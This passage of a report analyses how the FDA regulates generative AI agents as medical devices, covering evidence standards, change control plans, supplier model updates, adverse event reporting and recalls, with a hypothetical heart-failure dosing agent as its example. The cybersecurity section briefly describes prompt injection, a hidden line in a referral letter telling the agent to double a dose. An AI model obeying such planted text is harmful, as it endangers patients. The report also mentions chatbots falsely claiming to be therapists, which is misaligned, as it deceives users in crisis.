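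A prospective study follows patients after the device starts to influence their care, sometimes with random assignment to the device or to usual care. Only this form shows what happens when the agent's dose affects the next reading, which then affects the next dose. The FDA has not said which functions would need a prospective study, but none of the other four forms seems sufficient for the heart-failure agent's dosing. The developer could reduce the danger by having a nurse approve every dose change at first, and removing that step only if the nurse rarely has to intervene.

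### What counts as good enough

For clinical tests of devices with open-ended outputs, the FDA mentions three possible comparisons: an established clinical reference, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or the performance of a typical clinician in practice. It also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care patients would receive without it, including delayed care or none at all.

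The choice of comparison could decide whether the heart-failure agent passes. Many patients go weeks between appointments without anyone adjusting their diuretic, and almost any competent adjustment might improve on that. A clinic where a specialist nurse calls patients twice a week is a much stricter comparison. UpDoc's founders used the easier kind in their trial. Comparing a device with no care is fair if the device would go only to patients who otherwise get none, but once it is on sale, a clinic may use it to replace the nurse.

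Average results can also hide rare serious errors, which small studies are likely to miss. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. A developer who finds no serious errors in 3,000 cases can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 0.1%. One serious error would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

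At a serious error rate of 0.1%, an agent that made one decision a day for each of 10,000 patients would make about ten serious errors every day. A patient who used it daily for a year would have about a 31% chance of experiencing at least one, if the risk was the same and independent each day. To bring the upper limit down to 0.01%, the developer would need 30,000 cases without a serious error.

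The cases must also be independent and resemble those the agent will handle. Three thousand messages from 50 patients do not count as 3,000 independent cases, because each patient's messages reflect the same habits, illnesses and ways of describing them. A test set made of ten paraphrases of each of 300 scenarios has the same weakness.

The FDA acknowledges that some clinical confirmation studies may be too small to measure traditional effectiveness endpoints, and it asks how companies should choose endpoints and sample sizes. Few companies could afford a 30,000-patient trial before launch. A developer could run tens of thousands of simulated cases to look for rare errors, then use a much smaller clinical study to check whether the simulation is realistic and whether patients benefit. Some uncertainty about rare harms would remain at authorisation, and the FDA has asked whether monitoring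 after launch could compensate for it.

### The 2025 meeting on mental health devices

Generative mental health devices are particularly hard to assess with these methods. The conversation is the treatment, so a developer cannot hand the risky part to a fixed calculator as UpDoc did. A user may reveal thoughts of suicide gradually and indirectly, and an error could be fatal. Such a product could therefore rank near the top for consequences on the FDA's possible grid without taking any action.

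The Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed these devices in November 2025. MedTech Dive reported that William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. He also cited a study in *JMIR Mental Health* in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models reported using them for mental health. Experts at the meeting were concerned about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support.

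An account of the meeting by the law firm Hogan Lovells describes labelling that would explain the model's role, how the company handles data and when it updates the product, possibly as an "AI facts" label. Such a label could help a clinician choose a product, but someone in a crisis is unlikely to consult it. It also would not replace evidence that the device recognises danger.

A developer of a therapy agent would need to know how long a trial must last, what to compare the agent with and how to count suicidal crises. The FDA's device centre lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as in development. Until the FDA publishes that guidance, developers have to settle the design of each study with the agency.

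## Changing an agent after authorisation

An agent's developer may want to rewrite a prompt, connect another tool or adopt a newer foundation model within months of launch. The FDA authorised only the version it reviewed, so the developer has to work out which changes it can release after its own testing and which need FDA permission first.

### The default rule

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the manufacturer of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) before making a major change to the device's intended use or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, such as a significant change in design. This requirement also applies to improvements. Retraining a model so that it misses fewer sick patients may require a submission because it affects how well the device works.

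The rule for devices with premarket approval is stricter. Any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the approval, even if the effect is not significant.

The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change needs a submission. In its clearance letter to UpDoc, the insulin software company, the FDA reminded the company that it must review, approve and document design changes whether or not they need premarket review. For a 510(k) device, the company keeps those records in its own files, and the FDA might not see them until an inspection.

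This leaves a lot to the developer's judgement, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Correcting a spelling mistake in the heart-failure agent's prompt is plainly minor. Telling the agent to keep its messages short also looks minor, but could lead it to leave out a warning to call the clinic if the patient feels faint.

### The exception for planned changes

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make changes that follow the plan and would otherwise need a new submission. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes,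 or require notification if the changed device does not work as intended.

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, final guidance issued in August 2025, contains the FDA's recommendations for AI devices. It replaced the December 2024 version, which had the same title and three-part plan. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan becomes part of the device's authorisation, so the manufacturer must follow it.

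Most of the submissions with change plans that the FDA had reviewed by December 2024 were for devices that use machine learning, and the agency tailored many of its recommendations to these devices. The guidance assumes that a company collects new data, retrains its own model and measures the result. It illustrates this with six hypothetical devices that are not agents, including a patient monitor and a tool for analysing skin lesions.

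### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends including only a limited number, each justified and specific enough to test. The manufacturer should say how often it expects to update the device and whether people or the software itself will make the changes. It should also say whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or some will adapt to a particular hospital or patient.

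Changes suitable for a predetermined change control plan include retraining the device to improve its performance, accepting the same type of input from a new source (such as another make of camera), and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, but suggests setting limits on such updates and discussing them with the agency before applying.

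The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of the August 2025 version, describe four components:

- data management, including representative data from several sites and a test set kept apart from development;
- retraining, including which parts of the model may change, what triggers retraining and how the company will avoid overfitting, when a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new patients;
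- performance evaluation, including the study design, the pass marks and a check that features the company did not mean to change have not got worse;
- update procedures, including what users will be told, cybersecurity tests, monitoring in real use and the criteria for returning to an earlier version.

With a plan, the manufacturer still has to produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps it in its own records. The plan therefore reduces the time spent waiting for an FDA decision much more than it reduces testing.

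In the impact assessment, the manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients, and explains how the protocol's tests will control those risks. The manufacturer has to consider each change separately and in combination with the others. This is a good reason to keep the list short, since ten changes form 45 pairs.

The FDA also recommends that the labelling disclose the plan to users, and that the company update the labelling as it makes changes, including a summary of the device's current performance.

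### What falls outside a plan

The FDA reads a plan narrowly. In one of its examples, the maker of a hospital monitor has a plan to retrain its model to give fewer false alarms. After retraining, the company finds that the model can now also predict that a patient will become unstable. The company needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability, because the plan did not cover prediction or include a way to test it.

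In another example, the maker of the skin lesion tool wants to offer it directly to patients instead of to clinicians. That also needs a new submission, because use by patients carries risks that the plan did not address. The FDA says some changes may be unsuitable for any device's plan. It generally wants the indications for use (the conditions and patients a device is for) to stay the same, because it finds most changes to them difficult to assess in advance.

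A company can also depart from its plan by making a planned change but testing it differently. For example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings might retrain its model for a group of patients named in the plan, but have to use a different reference standard (the accepted measure of the right answer) from the one in the protocol. The FDA would then require a new submission, even though the plan listed the retraining.

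The FDA treats any failure to follow a plan as a deviation, whether the manufacturer cannot follow it or chooses not to. A deviation would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that companies may not sell, and the FDA could seize the device or seek an injunction. UpDoc's clearance letter is more lenient. It requires a new 510(k) only if a deviation results in a change that would need one under the default rule, and those penalties apply if UpDoc does not submit it. In its guidance, the FDA also strongly encourages companies to talk to the agency if they think a deviation is insignificant.

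Changing the plan itself generally requires a submission too. If the company and the FDA cannot agree on a plan during the original review, the company can withdraw it and the FDA may still authorise the device. An ambitious plan therefore need not prevent authorisation, although negotiating it could take time.

### Six changes to the heart-failure agent

Suppose the FDA has authorised a version of the heart-failure agent in which a nurse approves every dose change, and the developer is now considering six changes to the agent. The FDA has published no decision on any of these changes for such an agent, so the answers below are inferences from the general rules.

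| Change | Could a plan cover it? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | Probably, for a narrow purpose such as simpler language, with a full retest | Unsettled; some edits may need neither a plan nor a submission |
| New retrieval source | Probably, for a new edition of a guideline the agent already uses; probably not for the open web | Unsettled |
| New tool | Perhaps, for a second pharmacy's ordering system; probably not for software that reads heart scans | Fairly clear for the scans, unsettled for the pharmacy |
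| Supplier's model update | Perhaps, if the developer tests the new model before switching; no, if the supplier switches without warning | Unsettled |
| Wider dose range | Perhaps, up to a limit stated in the plan and supported by evidence | Unsettled for a generative agent |
| Removal of the nurse's approval | Very unlikely | Fairly clear |

Changes to an agent's prompt or retrieval source are hard to cover in a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan is meant only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and many of these edits would be too small to need one. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering a range of controls for changes to generative devices in its August 2026 discussion paper, from records in the manufacturer's quality system to authorisation before release. The agency asks which changes could be handled within the quality system, so developers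 do not yet have a clear rule to follow.

Adding a second pharmacy connection resembles the compatibility updates that the FDA considers suitable for a predetermined change control plan. But it is riskier for an agent than for most software, because the agent might misread how the new pharmacy's system reports failed orders. The plan's protocol would need to test simulated failures as well as successful orders. Connecting the agent to software that reads heart scans would give it a new type of input and probably a new medical function. In the FDA's skin lesion example, even switching to heat-sensing cameras falls outside a plan that covers ordinary ones.

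A cardiologist can widen the dose range for one patient, within limits the FDA has authorised, without changing the device. But if the developer raises the highest dose that any cardiologist can set, that changes the device. The developer would then need evidence that the agent still chose doses sensibly near the new limit, where mistakes would do more harm.

A developer would probably most like to plan for removing the nurse's approval, but a new submission, supported by an independent review of the supervised doses, is much more realistic. The developer might propose to drop the step after 20,000 dose recommendations if nurses had rejected fewer than one in 1,000. That condition is specific and easy to check, as the FDA asks, but a low rejection rate could mean either that the agent was nearly always right or that the nurses had stopped looking carefully. Removing the nurses would also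 let the agent change treatment by itself, which is arguably a major change in intended use.

### Why open-ended behaviour is hard to plan for

A plan suits the hospital monitor because its maker can define a successful update in advance. The model should give fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity should not fall by more than a set margin. The company can measure both on one test set. Each update also has to meet these criteria relative to the original device. If the company compared each version only with the one before and allowed a loss of one percentage point each time, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without any of them failing.

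A developer can briefly describe a change to an agent, but not its effects. One sentence added to a prompt may alter how the agent handles every conversation, including those about subjects the sentence does not mention. The requirement to check that nothing else has got worse then becomes very demanding, because the developer would need a test for everything the agent ought to do. According to Hall Render, the FDA acknowledges in its discussion paper that changes to generative devices may be difficult to specify fully in advance.

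The paper describes a possible way round this, which is to use the tests from the original authorisation as a baseline. After changing the model, prompt, retrieval method or guardrails, the manufacturer would repeat those tests on the device. This approach is attractive for agents because the manufacturer would only have to show that the changed device still performed well enough, without having to predict how the change would work.

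Retesting an agent after an update is only as reliable as the tests, because the update could make the agent better at most tasks but worse at one that nobody thought to test. Retesting makes most sense for changes whose likely effects the original tests were designed to measure, and it would need some new cases each time.

It is also unclear whether a plan could allow a developer to adopt any foundation model that passes a fixed set of tests. The FDA could object that this sets a standard for accepting changes but does not describe the changes themselves, as a plan must. A plan limited to new versions of one supplier's model, with the agent's tools and permissions unchanged, would be easier to defend.

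Even a good plan covers only changes that somebody makes. Lenz points out that under the FDA's quality management rules, a design change triggers verification after release, but a generative device's performance may drift without a distinct change. She thinks the quality rules may need updating as well.

### When the supplier changes the model

Many developers will rent access to another company's foundation model over the internet. The supplier may replace the model for all its customers at once. It could also change only a safety filter around the model, which could make the heart-failure agent start refusing to discuss drug doses.

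The default rule requires the manufacturer to make a submission before a significant change, which is impossible if it learns of the change only afterwards. The manufacturer is still responsible for the finished device. Once it discovers the change, the cautious course would be to return to the old model or suspend the affected functions until it has tested the new model and decided whether the change needs a 510(k). According to Covington, the FDA asks in the discussion paper how manufacturers should detect and respond to such updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls.

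The simplest technical control is version pinning. The developer's software requests a specific version of the model instead of the newest one, so the supplier's next release does not reach patients automatically. The developer can test the new release separately and switch when ready. Innolitics advises device companies to negotiate pinning and notice of changes with their suppliers now.

If the supplier eventually retires the old version, pinning only postpones the problem. If the supplier gave 180 days' notice and the new model needed a 510(k) that took 142 days to review, the median for AI devices in 2025, the developer would have 38 days to test the agent, fix any problems and write the submission. With an authorised plan for replacing the model, the developer could use the whole notice period for testing.

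However, the plan would have to allow for the supplier retiring the original model. If the protocol requires a side-by-side comparison with that model and the supplier has already switched it off, the manufacturer cannot follow the protocol and has deviated from the plan. The manufacturer could avoid this by recording the original agent's answers to the whole test set and writing the protocol to compare new answers with those records. That would work for single answers, but less well for long simulated conversations, in which a new model's first reply may change everything the simulated patient says next.

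Retiring a model could also cause problems for competitors. Under section 515C, a company that uses a device with a change plan as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, as it was before any changes were made under the plan. If that version depended on a retired model, nobody could run it. The competitor would have to rely on published results until the first company obtained clearance for an updated version.

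A contract can deal with some of these risks. Hall Render's lawyers advise companies to review their suppliers' commitments on versions, update notices, audit rights and incident response, and to plan for a loss of service. For an agent, the definition of an update matters as much as the length of notice, because a clause that covers only new models would not oblige the supplier to tell the developer about a new safety filter. The developer would also want the old and new versions to be available together for a period, and a right to return to the old one.

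A small device company may not be able to get such terms from a supplier with millions of other customers. It could instead download a model and run it on its own computers. The company would then have full control over versions, but it would be responsible for running the model securely and might have to accept a less capable one.

Repeated testing is a check on the supplier's promises. Innolitics says it published a set of questions for the FDA in October 2024. In one, the firm asked whether repeating a performance test every night, to catch unexpected model changes by a cloud supplier, would show that the device's configuration was stable.

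Nightly tests should catch large changes, such as an agent that suddenly refuses to discuss drugs. They are much weaker against rare errors. If a new model makes a dangerous mistake in one case in 200, a test of 100 independent cases has only about a 39% chance of including even one mistake (1 − 0.995^100). With 1,000 cases, the chance rises to about 99%. Running the same 100 cases every night would not close this gap, because a case that the new model handles correctly on Monday will probably give the same result on Tuesday. (Deciding whether a small fall in the score is real or just chance is a statistical problem common to all monitoring for drift.)

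A nightly test also finds a problem only after the new model has started talking to patients. If the supplier switches models just after one night's test, the agent could make decisions for a full day before the next. Nightly testing is therefore best as a backup to pinning the model version. The developer also has to decide beforehand what happens when a test fails. The heart-failure agent could stop proposing doses and pass patients to a nurse, provided the clinic had enough nurses.

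Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates" about how generative devices evolve. However, a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about, and its supplier may know about far more.

### A confidential file for model developers

In its discussion paper, the FDA suggests that foundation model developers could voluntarily submit a Foundation Model Device Master File directly to the agency, which would keep it confidential. With the developer's permission, a device manufacturer could then refer to the file in its own application, and FDA reviewers could read information that the manufacturer might never see.

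The FDA already accepts master files for devices. Innolitics reports that FDA staff suggested this route in 2024, when the firm asked about using a foundation model as a component of another company's device. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a partner at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to the FDA's practice with drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its recipe to a drug maker, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug.

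A file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, and its benchmark results, including results by patient group. It could also cover guardrails, audit logs and the developer's commitments to give notice of updates. The FDA would not be authorising the model for any medical use, so each manufacturer would still have to show that its finished device was safe and effective.

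The main objection is that model developers have little reason to file. According to Innolitics, the FDA refers in the discussion paper to a "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A general-purpose developer may earn only a small share of its revenue from medical devices. It would have to prepare the file, keep it current and perhaps promise not to change its product without notice, and it would receive no authorisation in return. It may also not want to tell a government agency in writing where its training data came from.

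Innolitics replies that openness could become a selling point. A device may be easier to clear if the FDA reviewer can find answers about its underlying model in a file, and this would give device companies a reason to choose that model. Hall Render's lawyers add that many manufacturers could use the same file, which would reduce duplicated work and help the FDA treat similar devices consistently. Keeping the file confidential also answers part of the objection, because the developer would not have to reveal its secrets to customers or competitors.

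These replies are reasonable but limited, as the capsule comparison shows. A capsule maker would lose much of its business if it refused to cooperate, because it sells largely to companies that need the FDA's approval, whereas a developer of a general-purpose model can do without medical customers. The selling point would probably appeal more to smaller developers, or to those that already want to sell to hospitals, than to a market leader, since device companies will use its model anyway.

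The FDA could encourage suppliers to file by asking them for less information. For controlling changes after authorisation, a version history and a firm promise to give notice of changes would be much more useful than a full account of the training data, and easier for the supplier to provide. The agency could also expect more testing from a manufacturer whose supplier had not filed, which would give device companies a reason to press their suppliers to file. This would be hard on a small company with no influence over its supplier, but the extra testing would address a gap in what the company knows.

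Because the file is confidential, the FDA might learn from it that a model tends to confuse two units of measurement, while the manufacturer of the heart-failure agent, which has to design safeguards against such errors, remains unaware. Updating the file would not protect patients by itself either. The supplier would still need to tell the manufacturer about the new model early enough for the manufacturer to test the agent before the old model became unavailable.

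## Reporting, correction and surveillance duties already in force

A developer that does not notice its supplier has changed the model may first learn of a problem when a patient gets sick. The developer then has the same binding duties for an agent as it would for an infusion pump, under title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 803 covers reports of harm, Part 806 covers corrections, and Part 820 covers complaints and the rest of the quality management system.

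### Who has to report harm

A manufacturer must send the FDA a medical device report within 30 calendar days of receiving information that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. The information can come from any source and only has to reasonably suggest a link, so the manufacturer cannot wait for proof, according to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations). Part 803 also counts user error among the ways a device can contribute to harm, so a manufacturer cannot ignore an event for that reason.

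An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent impairment. A hospital stay alone does not make an injury serious.

Other organisations have narrower duties, which the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out.

| Who | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 calendar days |
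| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 work days |
| Physician's office | No duty | No duty | No duty | None |

The manufacturer must report an event within five work days if it requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has designated that type of event for faster reporting.

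The exemption for physicians' offices matters for agents because many of the patients an agent could look after between appointments get their care from these offices. Doctors there and their patients can still report voluntarily.

Some manufacturers may report malfunctions in quarterly summaries instead of separately. Li (2022), in slides for the Food and Drug Law Institute, noted that this option does not cover deaths, serious injuries or, in general, device types less than two years old. So the maker of the first agent in a new device type would normally have to report each malfunction separately at first.

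### Complaints and corrective action

The current version of Part 820, the Quality Management System Regulation, took effect on 2 February 2026. It incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, but the FDA kept the scope of the old regulation (FDA, *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments*, 2024).

A complaint is any written, electronic or oral communication alleging that a device on the market is deficient, such as in its safety or performance. The manufacturer must evaluate each complaint to decide whether it must report the event to the FDA. The standard also requires the manufacturer to collect feedback after a device goes on sale and to correct the causes of problems so that they do not recur. If the manufacturer breaks these rules, the device is legally adulterated.

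This definition has an odd consequence for a conversational product. A patient might tell the heart-failure agent, "I ended up in hospital after that last dose." The message is arguably a complaint, and the manufacturer's software has received it, but no employee may have read it. Under Part 803, a company generally becomes aware of an event when an employee does, so the 30-day reporting period may not have begun. An FDA inspector could still reasonably ask why the company had no way of finding complaints in conversations it can read, so the safest course for the developer would be to search the conversations for such messages and send them to a person.

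Under the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), a manufacturer need not investigate a complaint if it has already investigated a similar one and records why no new investigation is needed. This is sensible for a defect like a cracked casing but riskier for an agent, because complaints about two wrong doses can look alike even when one came from a misread test result and the other from a failed pharmacy connection.

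Part 820 does not apply to companies that make only components, although the FDA encourages them to consider it. Components can include software, so the supplier of a foundation model would probably have no duty under Part 820 to record or investigate complaints. The device manufacturer has to investigate them, even if the supplier has the information the manufacturer needs.

### When a software fix is a correction

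Part 806 covers a company's fixes to devices already in use. A removal means physically taking the device away, which rarely applies to software. A correction includes modifying, adjusting or relabelling a device where it is. The eCFR's *Definitions* for Part 806 are broad enough to cover a new prompt.

The manufacturer must report a correction within 10 working days of starting it if the purpose is to reduce a risk to health. The harm at risk may be temporary or reversible, so the manufacturer may have to report a fix before anyone has been seriously hurt. It need not report the correction again if it has already done so under Part 803, according to the eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*. It must keep records of the corrections it does not report.

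These rules depend on a company being able to tell a safety fix from an ordinary improvement. A developer that edits its agent every week might describe the same edit in its release notes as "better reading of laboratory reports" or as "stops the agent using out-of-date kidney results". Only the second sounds like a correction, but the legal question is why the company made the change.

Recalls are corrections or removals of products that violate the law. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* describes them as voluntary, but the agency can order one if a company refuses to act. Recalls are easier for a cloud-hosted agent because its maker can correct every copy in minutes without anyone returning anything.

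### Duties the FDA can add

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to conduct surveillance of a class II or class III device. The FDA can do this if, among other grounds, the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, as with an agent that adjusts diuretics. The manufacturer must submit a plan within 30 days of the order and begin surveillance within 15 months. The FDA can generally require surveillance for up to 36 months. This timetable is slow for an agent, because the developer may have replaced the foundation model before surveillance begins.

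The FDA can require a post-approval study as a condition of premarket approval. Such a study follows patients to answer questions the original trials left open, such as how often a rare harm occurs. A 510(k) clearance has no equivalent condition, but special controls for the device type may require data collection after launch.

Section 524B, the cybersecurity provision Congress added in December 2022, applies to new submissions for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack, which would include almost any agent. The company must give the FDA a plan for monitoring and fixing security weaknesses after launch, provide updates and patches, and list the device's software components. For an agent, the plan should probably cover prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a line in a referral letter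 telling it to double a dose.

The manufacturer of a cleared device must collect feedback and respond to complaints and harms, but no general rule requires it to measure the device's clinical performance continuously. The FDA's clearance letter to UpDoc lists continuing duties including registration, labelling, adverse event reporting and good manufacturing practice, but not performance monitoring. The company's public summary describes no plan for such monitoring. The maker of a connected device must plan to watch for hackers, but it has to plan to watch for a decline in the quality of the device's medical decisions only if the FDA specifically requires it.

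### A misread blood test

Suppose the heart-failure agent adjusts doses without a nurse's approval, within a range set by a cardiologist. A laboratory report shows a patient's creatinine, a blood measure that rises as kidney function worsens, as 2.1 mg/dL, next to last month's 1.2. The agent mistakes 1.2 for the current value. The patient has gained two kilograms, so the agent raises the diuretic dose. Three days later the patient faints and goes to hospital with dehydration and a kidney injury.

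The emergency doctor sees a familiar problem, because diuretics often cause dehydration. The medication list shows the new dose under the cardiologist's name and does not mention software. A hospital must tell the manufacturer about a serious injury to which a device may have contributed, but the FDA does not require it to investigate beyond what it reasonably knows. The doctor treats the patient, stops the diuretic and may never learn that an agent chose the dose.

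A nurse at the cardiology clinic is more likely to find the mistake. She calls when the patient's morning weight does not arrive, hears about the admission and compares the laboratory report with the agent's notes. If the clinic is legally a physician's office, she does not have to tell anyone outside it. She will probably complain to the manufacturer because she wants the problem fixed. If she only corrects the dose, the FDA may never learn of the event.

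Once she complains, the manufacturer has 30 days to report the incident. The injury probably counts as serious if the hospital's treatment prevented permanent kidney damage. Even if the injury doesn't count as serious, the manufacturer must report the misreading as a malfunction, because the same mistake would be likely to cause a serious injury if it happened again. If the manufacturer then finds that the laboratory has just started printing old and new results side by side for all its patients, the need for an urgent fix could shorten the deadline to five work days.

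The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit* lists what the report must contain, and these requirements fit some parts of this event better than others.

| Information in the report | Likely entry |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Serious injury |
| Model, serial or lot number | The agent's software version |
| Operator: professional, patient or other | Unclear, since the agent acted alone |
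| Dates of implantation and removal | Not applicable |
| Whether anyone returned the device | Not applicable |
| Problem code | Probably an incorrect result |
| Description and narrative | The misreading, the new dose and the injury |

The report has no separate field for the supplier's model version, the prompt, the documents the agent retrieved or the order of its steps. A manufacturer can include these details in the narrative, but it could also write only that the software "provided an incorrect recommendation" and that the company had retrained the user.

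Investigators can easily miss how an error passed from one step to the next. After misreading the report, the agent may have written a summary saying that kidney function was stable, and a later step may have used that summary to choose the dose. An investigator who tested only the dosing step would find that it worked correctly. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) propose tracing an AI-related harm through five stages: the original weakness, the model's behaviour, the human response, the clinical decision and the injury. In this case the weakness was a confusing page layout, and there was no human response because nobody checked the dose. The method is useful but depends on a log of the agent's intermediate steps, which the reporting rules do not specifically require.

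The manufacturer also cannot rely on reproducing the error. If the agent misreads this particular report once in 50 attempts, there is about a 67% chance that 20 replays will show no error (0.98^20). The manufacturer would need about 150 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. If the supplier has already retired the model, the manufacturer cannot run any. It might then conclude in good faith that its investigation found no problem with the device.

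### What the reports and recalls show

The FDA says in a notice that it receives more than two million device reports a year, most of them about malfunctions. Very few concern AI. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 823 cleared AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of those reports.

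The reports were often incomplete. None included the location of the event, and 73% lacked information on whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Only two of the 943 concerned deaths, and in both cases nothing in the narrative suggested that the device was at fault. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two makers may have been more diligent about reporting, so more reports do not necessarily mean a worse product.

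Manufacturers also choose questionable codes. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, had a language model recode 1,841 reports on AI devices filed up to July 2025. The model's event type (death, injury or malfunction) differed from the manufacturer's in 119 of them. Four reviewers examined a sample of reports in which at least one code differed. When they had a preference, they favoured the model's event type 88% of the time and its description of the device problem 74% of the time. Because the sample contained only disagreements, these figures do not mean that most codes are wrong. In one case the manufacturer had recorded an injury, although the patient had died during an MRI scan.

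Recalls are a second source of evidence, and three groups have counted them: Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*; Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*; and Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

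| Study | AI devices | Data up to | Recalls found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | March 2024 | 162 recalls |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | August 2024 | 43 devices (4.8%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | November 2024 | 60 devices (6.3%), with 182 recall events |

The totals differ partly because one device can have several recalls. The gap between 43 and 60 devices is harder to explain, but may come from how each group matched devices to recall records.

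Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices generally. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Ren and colleagues saw the same pattern in their raw figures, where 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The link was much less certain once they allowed for other differences between the devices.

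Ren and colleagues found reports of usage problems for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, while Chen and colleagues found that manufacturers blamed use error for only two of 162 recalls and software design for 68. These findings could both be right, though they seem to disagree about human error. A user may struggle with a device because its design is confusing, so the same problem can be recorded as a usage problem in a report and as a design fault in a recall.

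Ren and colleagues report that 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in the FDA's database and no matching safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. They matched records by name and may have missed some. Even so, about half the recalls apparently came without any warning in the public reports.

Recalls affected 2.1% of stand-alone software devices, compared with 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware. Stand-alone software may be safer, but companies may also be fixing it with routine updates, which Lee and colleagues say they did not count unless the company labelled them as recalls. None of the studies reports separate results for agents, so the low rates are weak evidence that agents are safe.

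### Harms that nobody reports

The people who see a problem often have no reason to report it. In an example from Babic and colleagues, emergency doctors start to ignore a triage tool they find unhelpful. Nobody is injured and the software has not broken down, so the manufacturer hears nothing.

Other problems can't be detected from a report about one patient. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient is healthy, the device may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong. The FDA's system also has no category for drift, so a manufacturer has no obvious way to report declining accuracy unless it causes a reportable event.

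Heart failure makes such problems especially hard to see, because many patients are admitted to hospital anyway. Suppose 20% of 5,000 patients would be admitted in a year under ordinary care, and an agent that slightly overuses diuretics raises this to 22%. The agent has caused 100 extra admissions, but each looks like the other 1,000. Even if the manufacturer received a report on every admission, it would need a comparison group to find the excess.

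Checking a model's recommendations directly can find errors that injury reports may miss. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a review of 1,469 consultations at Kenyan clinics that used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients recorded no serious adverse events that researchers attributed to the model, so a system based on injury reports might have found nothing to investigate.

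### Whether the existing duties are enough

There is a good case for the existing duties, even though the form is outdated. Part 803 covers any device that may have contributed to a serious injury, whether the cause was a broken valve or a made-up blood pressure reading. It requires the manufacturer to investigate. An agent's manufacturer can record every step the software takes, which can give it much better evidence than the maker of a hip implant has. The FDA can also order surveillance under section 522 or write special controls for one type of agent without waiting for Congress. A general duty to monitor performance would burden the makers of many simple devices for little benefit.

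The objection is that most of these duties begin only when somebody notices a problem. A plausible but wrong dose is less likely to attract attention than a broken pump, and the agent may have replaced the clinician who would have questioned it. The FDA's additional powers could fill this gap, but only if the agency chooses to use them for a particular device or device type. For agents, this objection is more convincing than the case in favour, because the rules can deal with the misread blood test once the nurse complains but do little to ensure that anyone notices the error.

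Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers of AI devices send the FDA a quarterly update if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use have changed. They also suggest that manufacturers check whether similar patients get similar results. This would give the agency information that injury reports do not contain. But they acknowledge that a device's patient population can change without the manufacturer's knowledge, and a manufacturer can report such a change only if it monitors for one.

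## Measuring an agent's performance in use

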